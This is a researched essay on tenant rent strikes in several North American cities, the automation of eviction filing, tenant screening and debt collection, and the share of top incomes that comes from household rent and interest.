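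In January 2021, members of KC Tenants, a tenant union in Kansas City, chained themselves to courthouse doors and interrupted online hearings every day until the courts shut down, according to *Tenant Union Law*.

Nobody knows exactly how much rent went unpaid. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia projected that renters who had lost work would owe $7.2 billion by December 2020. Economists Mark Zandi and Jim Parrott put the total for all renters at about $57 billion in January 2021. The $46.6 billion in rental aid was more than six times the lower estimate but less than the higher one. Either way, public money paid much of the debt, and tenants who did not get aid still owed theirs.

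### Strikes against single landlords

Once the moratoria ended, tenants who withheld rent could again lose their homes. Unions increasingly targeted a single landlord with demands that the landlord could grant. Three strikes in 2025 and 2026 took place under very different legal conditions.

| | Bowen Tower, Raytown, Missouri | 75 Spencer Avenue, Toronto | 907 Valencia Street, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
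| Participation | Nearly 30 residents; 73 occupied flats | 38 of 72 flats pledged | A majority of tenants |
| Main demand | Repairs and limits on rent | No increase above the guideline | Fire repairs and maintenance |
| Length | October 2025 to January 2026 | March to September 2026 | From late February 2026 |
| Result | Lower rents, repairs promised, evictions dropped | Application withdrawn, organisers say | No announced settlement |
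| Other possible causes | Court rulings, a congressman's visit | Sale of the building, falling rents | Owner's debts, missing permits |

### Bowen Tower

Missouri law gives strikers little protection. A judge can make tenants deposit all their back rent before considering complaints about their flat's condition. KC Tenants had also supported the 2024 strikes at two Kansas City complexes. At one of them, Independence Towers, a judge had already put an outside company in charge after Fannie Mae accused the owners of neglecting repairs and payments, according to The Beacon's *Kansas City tenant union rent strike against federally backed landlords* (2024). The union there covered 65% of the 63 occupied flats. KCUR (2024), the local public radio station, reported that Fannie Mae provided $1.35 million for repairs during the strike. The tenants called this a "one-off bailout" and continued the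 strike until a new landlord settled.

Bowen Tower's tenants began organising in May 2025, after more than a week without hot water. The Kansas City Defender's *Bowen Tower Rent Strike*, a strongly pro-tenant account, reports that the union came to represent 47 of 73 occupied flats. Its members said that Charles Hill, whose California company owned the building, met them in August, promised formal negotiations and never came back. One resident, Elijah Brink, faced a rent increase from about $1,000 to $1,400 a month, according to KCUR's *Raytown's first tenant union goes on a rent strike* (2025).

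KC Tenants expected the strike to withhold $34,000 a month, but it withheld about $110,000 over four months, or $27,500 a month. At rents of around $1,000, that is 27 or 28 households. This is closer to the "nearly 30" residents Ledonne reported in *Kansas City tenants union ends 4-month rent strike* than to the union's figure of 47. Some members apparently supported the strike but kept paying rent.

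The owner filed eviction cases against 27 residents. The union described the cases as a response to the strike, though the *Defender* dates more than a dozen to September, before the strike began. Judges threw out some cases and cancelled $45,758 of rent debt. The settlement ended the remaining cases, fixed lower rents for two years and set deadlines for repairs (KCUR, *Raytown tenant union ends rent strike after agreement with landlord*, 2026). Rents fell by up to $150 a month. Tenants agreed to repay 35% of the withheld rent that the courts had not already dealt with. KC Tenants put this repayment at about $25,000, so the owner recovered about 23% of the total withheld rent.

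Hill had other reasons to settle besides losing $85,000. Axios' *Raytown renters win deal as tenant unions strengthen* (2026) attributes the renewed talks to the court rulings. Emanuel Cleaver, the senior Democrat on a congressional housing subcommittee, also visited in January to check whether the owner was meeting the conditions of its federal funding. The owner did not respond to any of these reporters, so nobody outside the company knows which pressure mattered most. The rulings were probably important, because they meant that evicting the strikers would not be quick and might not recover the rent.

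### 75 Spencer Avenue

In Ontario, landlords can ask a provincial board to approve rent increases above the yearly guideline to pay for renovations. MetCap Living, which manages 75 Spencer Avenue, applied in August 2024 for 2.9% on top of the 2.5% guideline, for a total of 5.4%. Luz Flores, who paid just over $1,200 a month, said this would cost her another $66, according to CityNews' *Another rent strike brewing in Toronto as landlord seeks retroactive increase* (2026). Tenants objected to paying for a renovated lobby and an office converted into a flat.

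Tenants in 38 of the 72 flats pledged to strike from 1 March 2026. An organiser called this a "super majority", though it is 53%. MetCap said it would not collect the extra amount until the board had ruled. Shete's *Dozens Participate in Rent Strike at Parkdale Building* quotes its chief executive as saying that the company "does not understand the concept of a rent strike". In the company's view, tenants were refusing their whole rent over a charge they did not yet have to pay.

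That made the strike expensive for the landlord compared with the rent increase at stake. If rents averaged $1,500 and all 38 households took part, they withheld $342,000 in six months. The extra 2.9% would have brought in about $38,000 a year from the whole building. But the tenants feared that one successful application would lead to others, and MetCap did not rule this out. MetCap had also lost to strikers in 2017, when tenants in more than 300 of its flats withheld rent for three months over similar increases. It then made no such applications in the neighbourhood for years. Parkdale Organize's *Parkdale Tenants Announce Rent Strike* adds that MetCap sold most of its buildings there in 2021.

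In September 2026 organisers announced that MetCap had withdrawn the application. CityNews' *Landlord withdraws rent increase after tenant strike at Toronto apartment* (2026) gives only their account and doesn't mention what happened to the withheld rent. The weekend before the announcement, tenants had travelled to Montreal to confront the new owner, who had bought the building in May. A buyer who had not paid for the lobby may have cared less about recovering its cost. Rents in Ontario had also been falling for three years, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026), so the landlord would have gained less by replacing strikers. Still, the previous owner and MetCap had kept the application open for a year and a half before the strike, so the strike probably contributed.

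### 907 Valencia Street and the duty to bargain

San Francisco, unlike Raytown and Toronto, has a law that requires landlords to deal with tenant associations. Under the 2022 ordinance, tenants in at least half the occupied homes of a building with five or more homes can form an association. The landlord must then attend meetings on request and confer with it in good faith. If the landlord refuses, tenants can ask the city's Rent Board for a rent reduction.

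Under the law, the landlord has to discuss the tenants' demands but doesn't have to accept any of them. A rent reduction lowers what a tenant owes, but a tenant who simply withholds rent can still face an eviction case. Our City, a campaign group that helped write the law, therefore overstates tenants' rights when it tells them they can legally stop paying if a corporate landlord won't negotiate.

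The dispute at 907 Valencia began with a fire in February 2025. The owner, Mosser Living, told tenants in 23 flats to leave temporarily for building work. Tenants found that it had no permits, and those in 14 flats stayed. Mission Local's *Tenants facing temporary eviction after fire dig in on demands* (2025) reports that they wanted firmer promises about relocation and their return. In June a judge refused to extend the evictions because Mosser still had no permits, so the tenants had won the right to stay before they went on strike.

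The tenants began withholding rent in late February 2026 to get the fire damage and other defects repaired. Mosser sent workers to inspect their flats after hearing of the plan, according to Mission Local (2026). The city already had 18 open complaints about the building, so city inspectors may also have prompted the inspections. Neither side appears to have announced a settlement.

Mosser's finances make the strike hard to judge. Notices had warned that a court could appoint a manager for 14 of its buildings, with 428 homes, because of missed payments. Losing rent quickly hurts a company in that position, but the company may have no money for repairs. Some tenants have lived there under rent control for 30 to 50 years, so Mosser could probably charge much more for their flats if they left.

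### Strikes that stalled

An association and a landlord's duty to bargain did not guarantee other San Francisco tenants an agreement. Four tenants at 781 O'Farrell Street faced eviction after striking for more than a year, according to San Francisco Public Press' *More Tenderloin tenants face eviction amid rent strike*. A large landlord can easily take four households to court one by one.

Strikers at 434 Leavenworth Street in San Francisco were offered lower rent but apparently lost the offer. San Francisco Public Press' *Landlord tenant spat persists in Tenderloin building where resolution seemed possible* reports that Ballast Investments and Brookfield Properties acquired the building in 2023 as part of a purchase of 2,165 flats in foreclosure. Rent withheld in one building matters little to owners of that size. In Toronto, the board that hears landlord-tenant disputes ordered repairs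 to around 100 flats on Lawrence Avenue West but also ordered the tenants to end their strike in August 2024, ten months after it began.

In Philadelphia, withholding rent from a failing landlord did not get a building repaired. Tenants of Brith Sholom House, a block for older and disabled people, began organising to withhold rent in 2019, according to Zane (2026), in *Law, Political Economy, and Organizing for Tenant Power*. The city then revoked the owner's licence to collect rent, but leaks, bedbugs and failing air conditioning continued. The building went into foreclosure, and about 120 tenants stayed and lobbied politicians until the public housing authority bought it for $24 million in 2024. It was so badly damaged that they had to move out during repairs, with housing vouchers and a right to return. Zane plausibly credits their organising for the purchase, though the tenants needed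 a public buyer to get what they wanted.

A private buyer can also decide that old debts are not worth pursuing. In March 2026, Summit Properties bought 93 New York buildings from the bankrupt Pinnacle Group. Black Enterprise's *Tenant Victory* (2026) reports that Summit later agreed not to pursue arrears from tenants who kept up with their rent, in an agreement covering more than 5,000 flats. A tenant union negotiated this, but many of the debts came from hardship rather than a strike, and the deal also helped Summit by giving tenants a strong reason to start paying.

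### New York's rent freeze

New York tenants' largest recent gain did not require a rent strike. On 25 June 2026 the city's Rent Guidelines Board, which sets the maximum yearly rise for rent-stabilised flats, voted 7–1 to freeze rents on one- and two-year leases. The freeze applies to leases starting from 1 October and covers about 2.4 million tenants.

New York City's mayor appoints the board that sets rent increases for rent-stabilised apartments. *New Yorkers Won a Rent Freeze. But We Can't Stop There* (Kumar and Rosenthal, 2026) describes how canvassers collected over 20,000 signatures from rent-stabilised tenants before the 2025 election, demanding that the next mayor freeze rents. Zohran Mamdani made a freeze his main promise and won with more than a million votes. Tenants then testified at the board's hearings, where they outnumbered landlords appearing in person by ten to one. An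 earlier mayor's board had frozen rents three times, but only on one-year leases.

If the board would otherwise have allowed a 3% increase, a rent freeze saves a tenant paying $1,500 a month $45 a month. That is less than some of Bowen Tower's tenants won, but the freeze reaches tens of thousands of times as many people, and none of them had to risk eviction. It doesn't cover unregulated flats or require landlords to fix anything.

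Owners object that their costs keep rising while their rents do not. Kumar and Rosenthal reply that landlords' profits grew by 30% in four years, but an average can include buildings that lose money. Pinnacle's buildings were mostly rent-stabilised, and it had left utility bills unpaid and owed the city nearly $13 million in taxes and fines. Low rents might explain these debts, but so might neglect or too much borrowing. If other owners end up in the same position, a rent freeze may leave tenants with cheaper flats but fewer repairs.

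A freeze can also end with the next election. Under Mamdani's predecessor, Eric Adams, the same board raised rents by 12% over one term. But tenants who win through elections don't depend on their landlord needing the rent, because even a landlord rich enough to ignore a year-long strike can't charge more than the board allows.

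## Automated tenant screening, eviction filing and debt collection

Tenants who strike against a single landlord depend on eviction being slow and expensive, and software has made its first steps quicker and cheaper. Suppose a tenant in Houston joins 49 neighbours in withholding rent. Her missed payment can lead to a notice, a court case, a public record and a lower screening score when she next applies for a flat, and software can automate much of each step.

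### From a missed payment to a court case

Large landlords generally keep their rent accounts in property management software, which can list every overdue tenant the day after rent is due. The list shows only that the rent hasn't arrived, so someone still has to find out which tenants are on strike, which have lost their jobs and which sent a payment that got lost.

The landlord can also generate the notices automatically. Texas requires only one to three days' notice before an eviction case, according to *When eviction becomes business as usual* (2026), a study of court records by the housing advocacy group Texas Housers. For the case itself, EasyEviction's marketing piece *Preparing for Growth* advertises bulk uploads, automatic document generation and automatic checks for tenants in the military, who have extra protection under federal law. The company says these features let an in-house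 attorney manage a high volume of cases, so it still expects a lawyer to be involved.

Multifamily Insiders, an industry website, warns that one typo in a filing can delay an owner by another 30 days. Software should prevent some typos, but a mistake in its template could appear in all fifty cases.

Cheaper paperwork may already have led to more lawsuits over consumer debt. In The New York Times' *It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026), the Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom says that "the marginal cost has gone down", which makes smaller debts worth suing over. In a 2025 report, the National Center for State Courts raised the possibility that AI filing systems were partly responsible for a rise in debt claims. Eviction cases, however, fell slightly across the places the Eviction Lab tracks, from 1.25 million in 2024 to 1.23 million in 2025.

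### Suing tenants to make them pay

Many landlords who file eviction cases don't want the flat back. In 2024, the Forest Oaks complex in Bexar County, Texas, filed 128 cases, 88 of them against just 19 tenants. One tenant faced a new case every month. Texas Housers looked at such serial filings, meaning repeated cases against the same tenant in the same home. It found that they made up 37.5% of cases at the county's 30 most frequent evictors and 44% at the most frequent evictors in Harris County, which includes most of Houston. Courts dismissed many of these cases, often after the tenant paid.

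Landlords' use of eviction cases to collect rent and fees is older than today's AI systems. Leung, Hepburn and Desmond (2020) described it across the United States. *Every Month Like Clockwork*, a study of Washington, D.C., from 2014 to 2019, found that larger landlords were more likely to file repeatedly against the same tenant and that their serial cases were less likely to end in removal, according to NLIHC's *Large Landlords More Likely to Engage in Serial Eviction Filing*. In Baltimore, which had 125,000 rental homes, landlords filed roughly 140,000 cases a year, but only 6,500 led to a removal, according to older figures in the Network for Public Health Law's *Deterring Serial Eviction Filing* (2025).

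Landlords seldom recover back rent through eviction proceedings, according to research by the Legal Services Corporation, a legal aid funder, described in *New research finds evictions rarely result in wins for landlords or tenants* (Childress, 2025). For a landlord who files often, the profitable cases are probably those that end early because the tenant pays.

### How cheaper filing changes the choice between evicting and bargaining

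Suppose the Houston landlord could end the strike by forgiving $600 of each tenant's arrears. The landlord could also sue first, hope that some tenants pay in full when they receive the court papers, and settle with the rest. If *p* is the share of tenants who give in and *c* is the cost of filing each case, suing first is cheaper when

**p × $600 > c.**

Harris County charges $139 to file an eviction case. If staff and lawyer time adds $400 per case, *c* is $539, and suing first makes sense only if about 90% of tenants would give in. If software cuts that $400 to $60, *c* falls to $199 and the share needed falls to about 33%.

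The table shows the landlord's costs if 20 of the 50 strikers give in.

| | Settle at once | Sue by hand, then settle | Sue with software, then settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing costs | $0 | $26,950 | $9,950 |
| Arrears forgiven | $30,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Total | $30,000 | $44,950 | $27,950 |

Software gives the landlord a reason to sue all the strikers before bargaining, and the landlord then bargains with 30 strikers instead of 50. Some of those 30 may have joined only because 50 people were striking, so the strike could shrink further.

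Software has much less effect on the cost of evicting tenants who hold out. If each eviction costs $4,000 in lost rent, empty weeks, cleaning and fees, evicting 30 tenants costs $120,000, while settling with them costs $18,000. Unless the landlord can relet the flats for much more, it should still settle.

Texas Housers recommends raising filing fees and lengthening notice periods to discourage routine lawsuits. In this example, a fee $200 higher would raise the share of tenants who must give in from 33% to about 67%. The increase would achieve much less if landlords could add the fee to tenants' bills.

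### What still takes time

A landlord who generates fifty cases in an afternoon still needs a court to decide them. Courts decide cases fastest when tenants don't appear and lose by default. If all fifty tenants appear and contest their cases, the court has to find time for each one. The tenants would probably have no lawyers. In the Harris County cases that did not end in default, only 1% of tenants and 7% of landlords had a lawyer.

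After a judgment, an officer still has to come to the building, where neighbours can gather as they did in Glasgow and Barcelona. A prepaid meter can cut off a household without anyone visiting, but a landlord can't empty a flat that way. After an eviction, the landlord has to clean the flat and find a new tenant, and filling fifty flats at once could take months.

### How an eviction case follows a tenant

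The Houston tenant may win her strike and still have a court record. Screening companies, which sell landlords reports on applicants, may still see a dismissed case. They can collect these records cheaply. An undergraduate, Kind (2026), wrote a program that gathered 15,039 eviction cases from one Florida county's website.

Eviction records can be hard to match to the right person. Texas Housers found more than 50 names that appeared in cases at more than one of Harris County's most frequent evictors, but often couldn't confirm that a name belonged to the same person in each case. A screening company may mistakenly attribute someone else's eviction case to an applicant. In 2023, TransUnion agreed to pay $15 million to settle federal allegations about its tenant screening, including that it had failed to ensure its eviction records were accurate.

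Federal law requires screening companies to use reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate. A landlord who rejects an applicant because of a report must tell them so, and the applicant can dispute mistakes. But by the time the company corrects its report, someone else may have rented the flat.

Some states seal eviction records, which hides them from the public. Sealing can keep cases out of large data collections, which is why the Eviction Lab's 2025 counts for Minnesota and Las Vegas were lower than the courts' own. It works less well if a company has already copied the record. Strikers could therefore ask early in settlement talks for their cases to be dismissed and the records sealed.

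Screening companies may also reduce an applicant's history to a single score. Mary Louis, a Black woman applying for a flat in Massachusetts in 2021, learned by email that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy, according to the Associated Press (2024). The service used a SafeRent Solutions score that landlords could not adjust. Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented Louis, says the score ignored housing vouchers, even though public housing authorities pay an average of more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. Her lawsuit, *Louis v. SafeRent*, alleged that the score discriminated by race and income.

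SafeRent argued that it wasn't responsible because landlords made the final decision. The US Justice Department backed the tenants' argument that the score still affected access to housing, and the judge refused to dismiss those claims, Fortune (2024) reports. The case then settled for $2.275 million, so no court decided whether the score was discriminatory.

Under a settlement, SafeRent must leave its score, and any recommendation based on it, out of certain reports for five years. Landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant does not have a voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). The settlement does little for a rent striker who has an eviction case but no voucher.

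Tenants have more to lose by joining a strike, even a successful one, when it leaves them with a record that makes the next flat harder to get. This probably deters tenants who expect to move soon more than those who plan to stay for decades.

### RealPage and the rent on the next flat

If the Houston tenant loses her home, pricing software may affect the rent on her next one. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued the company in 2024, alleging that its use of confidential data from competing landlords helped them raise rents together. Higher rents elsewhere weaken a strike because an evicted tenant has to pay more for her next home and her landlord can earn more by replacing her.

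RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data when recommending rents and to stop gathering such data through market surveys, ProPublica reports. According to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*, some of the data RealPage uses to train its software must be at least a year old, and the software's recommendations can be accepted automatically only if the landlord turns that setting on. A court-appointed monitor checks that RealPage complies.

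MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) describes the court's approval as final in its headline but preliminary in its summary. The court had already approved a settlement with the landlord Greystar in March, according to Fowler's *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (2026). It later issued a final judgment covering another landlord, LivCor, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026).

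Lawyers disagree about how much will change. Reed Smith, a law firm, takes the settlement to mean that competing landlords must set their prices independently. Morris, Manning & Martin's *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025) tells landlords they can carry on "mostly with business as usual". The settlement leaves the software in use, and landlords can still raise rents when flats are scarce. New York State went further in 2025 by banning the use of algorithms to coordinate rents.

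### How an AI debt collector works

Collection agencies may contact tenants who leave owing rent, and they increasingly use automated callers. Altur, a start-up that sells AI callers, places more than 2.5 million debt calls a month, according to Futurism's *Debt Collectors Are Being Replaced With AI Agents*.

Voice systems for debt collection usually combine three programs. One turns the debtor's speech into text, a language model chooses a response, and a third program reads it aloud. The model may also look up an account or record a promise to pay. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) presents a Thai system that can only choose sentences from a list approved by the creditor, to keep it from making illegal threats. The system has to confirm who has answered before it mentions the debt.

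Training raised the number of test scenarios the system passed from 15 to 40 out of 43. But the tests used scripted customers and checked only the rules that a computer could verify, which were 8 of the 35 in a typical procedure.

An AI agent that follows its script can also have the wrong account balance. *Futurism* describes a man named Ben who got a call from an AI agent about a $266 dispute with a former landlord that he had already settled. The agent at first refused to transfer him, and a human later confirmed that he owed nothing.

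US law presumes that a collector who calls more than seven times in seven days is harassing the debtor. It also treats AI-generated voices as "artificial" voices, so callers generally need consent to use them. But the main US debt collection law generally covers outside collectors, not landlords collecting their own rent. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system.

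John McNamara, a former federal regulator who now works for a company that sells collection technology, thinks using AI to decide when to contact debtors and what payment plan to offer is less risky than using it to call them. National Law Review's *AI in Debt Collection* reports that he warns of a continuing risk of lawsuits from outbound voice bots.

### Whether AI callers collect as much as people

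The best field evidence comes from a Chinese consumer lender. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 22 million overdue debts, including two groups that allowed a fair comparison.

The first group was small debts. The lender left nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal outstanding to AI callers, while human callers took over larger ones within six days. Choi and colleagues compared borrowers just below and just above 300 yuan. After a month, AI callers had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount, and after a year they were still about 5 points behind.

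The lender randomly assigned some larger debts to either AI or human callers for the first calls. By the sixth day, when humans took over all the cases, the AI group had repaid 12 points less than the human group. The gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30 but had barely narrowed further after a year. Borrowers whom AI had called first were also 1 to 2 points more likely to miss each of their next twelve payments.

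Borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to an AI caller than to a human one, and less likely to keep the promises they made to the AI. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding. *Personal Communication in an Automated World* (Laudenbach and Siegel, 2025) similarly reports that late borrowers who spoke to a bank agent were more likely to catch up, and that a likeable voice affected payment.

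These results may understate what current systems can do. The Chinese lender's AI used an obviously synthetic voice, followed scripts and sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories. Upgrades during the study helped it collect more in the first five days, but human callers collected less after that, and the total hardly changed.

Newer tests mostly use simulations. *Everyone is unique* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models in negotiations with simulated debtors. Most models reached agreement in fewer than 75% of cases and conceded too much, although GPT-4o reached agreement in 89%. The models are already old, and a simulated debtor loses nothing by agreeing to pay. In *Debt collection*, Parloa, which sells AI agents, claims 29.4% more payment commitments, but given the Chinese results, commitments are weak evidence of money collected.

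An AI caller can also be worth using when it collects less than a person would, because each call costs almost nothing. When Choi and colleagues subtracted callers' pay, the gap between AI and human callers on the Chinese lender's smallest debts was no longer statistically significant after about eight months. A former tenant who owes $195 may therefore keep getting calls that it would not have been worth paying a person to make.

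Individual offers may threaten a strike more than calls do. According to PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (2026), lenders already let borrowers ask AI systems for more time or smaller payments, and staff review cases where the terms are still too high. This can help struggling borrowers get relief quickly, but a landlord could use a similar system to make fifty private offers in one evening, starting with the tenants most likely to accept. The Boyle Heights strikers refused individual meetings to avoid being divided this way, and refusing may be harder when the offer arrives by text message at night.

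### Software on the tenants' side

Tenants can use the same public records. Texas Housers used court data to identify the properties with the most eviction filings, which could help an organiser decide where to start. In New York, the free website Who Owns What lets tenants look up other buildings connected to their landlord, even if a different company owns each one on paper. The Houston tenant could look for tenants in her landlord's other buildings before the landlord had sued anyone.

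Other tools help people respond to a case. Massachusetts tenants can fill in a questionnaire in MADE, a free program that uses their responses to prepare an answer to an eviction lawsuit. SoloSuit does something similar for people sued by debt collectors. Alongside the strike against Equity Residential, the Debt Collective built an online form that produces letters disputing rent debts.

Disputing a debt is most useful when the collector's records are poor. In May 2026, the Colorado Supreme Court ruled that a debt buyer had broken state law by suing without properly documenting that it owned the debt, according to the newsletter AR Daily Digest (2026). A debtor who never replies to a lawsuit may lose by default before anyone asks for such documents.

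These tools cannot create a legal defence where none exists. A tenant who withholds rent to protest a lawful increase can file a perfect answer and still lose. General-purpose chatbots have also invented court cases, which could embarrass a tenant who cited one at a hearing.

But tenants don't all have to win in court to change the landlord's calculation. If only 15 of the 50 gave in, because tenants had help with their court answers and stayed in regular contact, suing first would cost the Houston landlord $30,950 even with software, slightly more than settling at once.

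## How much of the wealthy's income comes from household rent and debt payments

Unlike the Houston landlord, most of the richest Americans do not live on rent. Rent and interest paid by ordinary households probably make up 4% to 13% of the top 1%'s income, and a slightly smaller share for the top 0.1%. The ranges are wide because the national accounts record what households pay much better than they record who ends up with the money.

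### What households pay

American tenants paid $776.7 billion in rent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal consumption expenditures*. The national accounts' figure for all housing spending is about $3.3 trillion because it includes imputed rent, the amount homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. The Bureau estimated imputed rent at $2.2 trillion in 2023. Homeowners don't actually pay this rent, so nobody can withhold it, and it shouldn't be counted in the share of the wealthy's income that comes from household payments.

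Imputed rent, the income homeowners are counted as earning from their own homes, can also make landlords look richer than they are. The Bureau of Economic Analysis put it at $790.4 billion in 2024, nearly five times the $163 billion that individual landlords earned from tenants after costs. The economist Matthew Rognlie showed in 2015 that housing accounted for most of the long-run rise in capital's share of income in large rich countries, after allowing for depreciation. But much of the housing income in such figures is homeowners' imputed rent.

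Households and nonprofit organisations also paid $1,194 billion in interest in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Monetary interest paid*. In 2024, homeowners paid $475 billion in mortgage interest, and people paid $655 billion in interest on other debts. Narrower measures put mortgage interest at $385 billion and other interest at $551 billion.

These figures leave out repayments of principal. On a new 30-year mortgage of $300,000 at 6.5%, the borrower pays $1,896 a month. In the first month, $1,625 of that is interest and the other $271 repays principal, which isn't income for the lender. But a borrower on strike withholds all $1,896, and a lender with bills to pay may need the principal as much as the interest.

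### Who collects the rent

In *Towards a Methodology for Measuring Rental Property Ownership in the United States*, Kestelman, Diamond and colleagues (2026) used tax and business records to trace the owners of rental housing in 11 metropolitan areas. Individuals owned about 61% of the housing in their own names and another 7.6% through companies with one or two shareholders. Larger businesses owned 25%, and public bodies 0.7%.

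The paper describes these as shares of rental units in one passage and shares of rental properties in another, and the difference is large. The Census Bureau's *2024 Rental Housing Finance Survey* counts 49.7 million rental homes, 39% of them in properties with 50 or more homes. Individuals own 59.6% of single-family rentals, according to CRE Daily's *Single-Family Rental Ownership Remains Individual-Led*, but only 4.6% of the homes in the largest properties, according to *Who Owns America's Apartments*, Bruen's report for the apartment owners' trade association.

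Combined across property sizes, the Census survey's figures imply that individuals own about 58% of properties but only 32% of homes. The first figure is close to Kestelman and colleagues' 61%, so their result may describe properties better than homes. However, the survey doesn't identify who owns a company, and some of its corporate landlords are really one person.

Many individual landlords are not rich. Kestelman and colleagues found that in 2019, 43% of landlords who owned property in their own names had incomes below $100,000, and only 4.3% had incomes above $1 million. Nearly a third of individual landlords had no wages. For a retired landlord with no pension, rent could be almost all of h, the household payment share in the earlier formula. A quarter of people who owned rental housing through larger businesses had incomes above $1 million.

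Landlords listed on the stock market own a smaller share of rental homes than their prominence suggests. Vivmark Residential owns 184,000 apartments, about 0.4% of the country's rental homes. Corporations and real estate investment trusts (companies that own property and pass most of the income to shareholders) together own 1.8% of single-family rentals.

Some of the rent goes to lenders. Individual owners of rental property paid $96.8 billion in interest in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, or about 59 cents for every dollar of rent they kept. The interest figure may include loans on some commercial property, so the ratio for housing alone could be lower.

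About a third of households in England rent, much as in the United States, but nearly half of England's renters pay a council or a housing association. A rent strike by those tenants would directly cost wealthy people very little. If top incomes in the two countries were otherwise alike, household rent would therefore make up a smaller share of top incomes in England.

### Who collects the interest

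A rich person with $1 million in a bank that makes mortgages is indirectly lending to homeowners. In *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, Mian, Straub and Sufi (2020) traced such links through banks and funds. They found that claims on household and government debt made up half of the financial assets rich Americans had accumulated since the early 1980s.

In a later version of the paper, Mian and colleagues find that the top 1% financed much of the rise in middle-class borrowing before 2008, and then the growth of federal debt afterwards. This makes household debtors less important to rich savers. American governments paid $1,398 billion in interest in 2024, more than households did.

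Researchers disagree about how much the rich lend, because they often have to infer people's savings from the interest they report for tax. If the average interest rate is 1%, someone who reports $35,000 of interest seems to own $3.5 million of bonds and deposits. But Smith, Zidar and Zwick, in *Top Wealth in America*, found that the richest earn about 3.5 times the average rate. At 3.5%, that person owns only $1 million. The higher rate comes partly from riskier loans, so the rich may have lent less than some estimates imply but face a greater risk of default on those loans.

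Pension funds also receive rent and interest, mostly on behalf of people outside the top 1%. According to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*, in early 2026 the wealthiest 1% held 6.6% of entitlements to traditional pensions, which promise a set income, and 11.8% of those in individual workplace retirement accounts. A fall in pension funds' income would therefore hurt many more teachers and nurses than billionaires, although employers or taxpayers may have to make up a shortfall in a traditional pension.

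The government receives part of the interest. It owns the federal student loans described earlier, and the Federal Reserve holds roughly $2 trillion of mortgage-backed bonds. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee payment on their bonds, so investors still get their money when a homeowner stops paying. The first losses from a mortgage strike could therefore fall on these two government-backed firms rather than on wealthy bondholders.

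### An estimate for the top 1% and top 0.1%

*Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2019) provides the best available breakdown of top incomes, using tax records from 2014. It studies business owners whose firms pass profits directly to them for tax purposes. These profits make up 30% to 40% of the income of the top 1%. A typical firm owned by someone in the top 0.1% is a car dealer, drinks distributor or large law firm with about 100 employees and $20 million in sales.

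When such an owner died or retired, profits fell by about three-quarters compared with similar firms. Smith and colleagues therefore count three-quarters of these profits as a return to the owner's work, contacts and reputation. This lowers capital's share of top 1% income to 48%, from the 55% estimated by Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. By this estimate, roughly half of top incomes don't come from owning housing, loans or shares. The estimate doesn't measure whether owners work hard or deserve the money.

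The top 1% received about $3 trillion in income in 2014. The American economy grew by about two-thirds in dollar terms over the next decade, so the same share would have been about $5 trillion in 2024. The top 0.1% own about 46% of the top 1%'s wealth. If they also receive 46% of its income, they would have received about $2.3 trillion in 2024.

Estimating how much of this came from ordinary households requires first subtracting running costs from rent. The Census survey suggests that repairs, taxes, insurance and other costs take about half of rent, so 40% to 60% of the $740 billion that tenants paid in 2024 might reach owners and their lenders. Adding household interest of $936 billion to $1.138 trillion gives a total of $1.23 trillion to $1.58 trillion.

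Nobody publishes the share of household rent and debt payments that reaches the top 1%. The top 1% of earners hold 12.7% of real estate wealth, according to Redfin's *Top 20% of Earners Hold Nearly 60% of America's Real Estate Wealth*, while the wealthiest 1% own a little under a third of all household wealth. Estimating the top 1%'s share of these payments at 15% to 40% allows for error in both directions. For the top 0.1%, who hold 10.1% of household deposits, 5% to 15% seems reasonable.

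| | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income, 2024 | About $5 trillion | About $2.3 trillion |
| Assumed share of household rent and interest | 15–40% | 5–15% |
| Amount received | $185–633 billion | $62–237 billion |
| Household payment share | 4–13% | 3–10% |

The upper figures are probably too high. They leave out what lenders spend on staff and lose on bad loans, and 13% of income would be about a quarter of everything the top 1% earn from capital. But even at 13%, a strike that withheld a tenth of all household rent and interest, with nothing recovered later, would directly cost the top 1% only 1.3% of their income, or 0.4% if the true share is 4%.

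### How mass default spreads

These direct losses don't include the damage unpaid debts can do to a bank. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans, financed with $92 from depositors and other creditors and $8 from its shareholders. If it loses $8 on the loans, the shareholders have nothing left. If the bank recovers 60% of each bad loan, this happens when a fifth of the loans fail.

Smaller losses matter too. If the bank loses $2, its shareholders' stake falls to $6. To keep that stake at 8% of its loans, the bank must raise new money or cut its remaining $98 of loans to $75. A factory owner who has never had a tenant might then be unable to renew a loan. Each lender that sells assets to raise cash also lowers the value of other lenders' assets.

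Lenders to landlords have more protection, because the landlord's stake absorbs the first losses. In the Census survey, the average property with 50 or more homes is worth $34 million and has $17.1 million of outstanding debt. The price of the invented building fell by 42% when buyers expected a quarter of the rent never to arrive. The same fall would leave the average large property worth $19.8 million, which is still enough to cover its debt. Many buildings, however, have bigger loans than the average.

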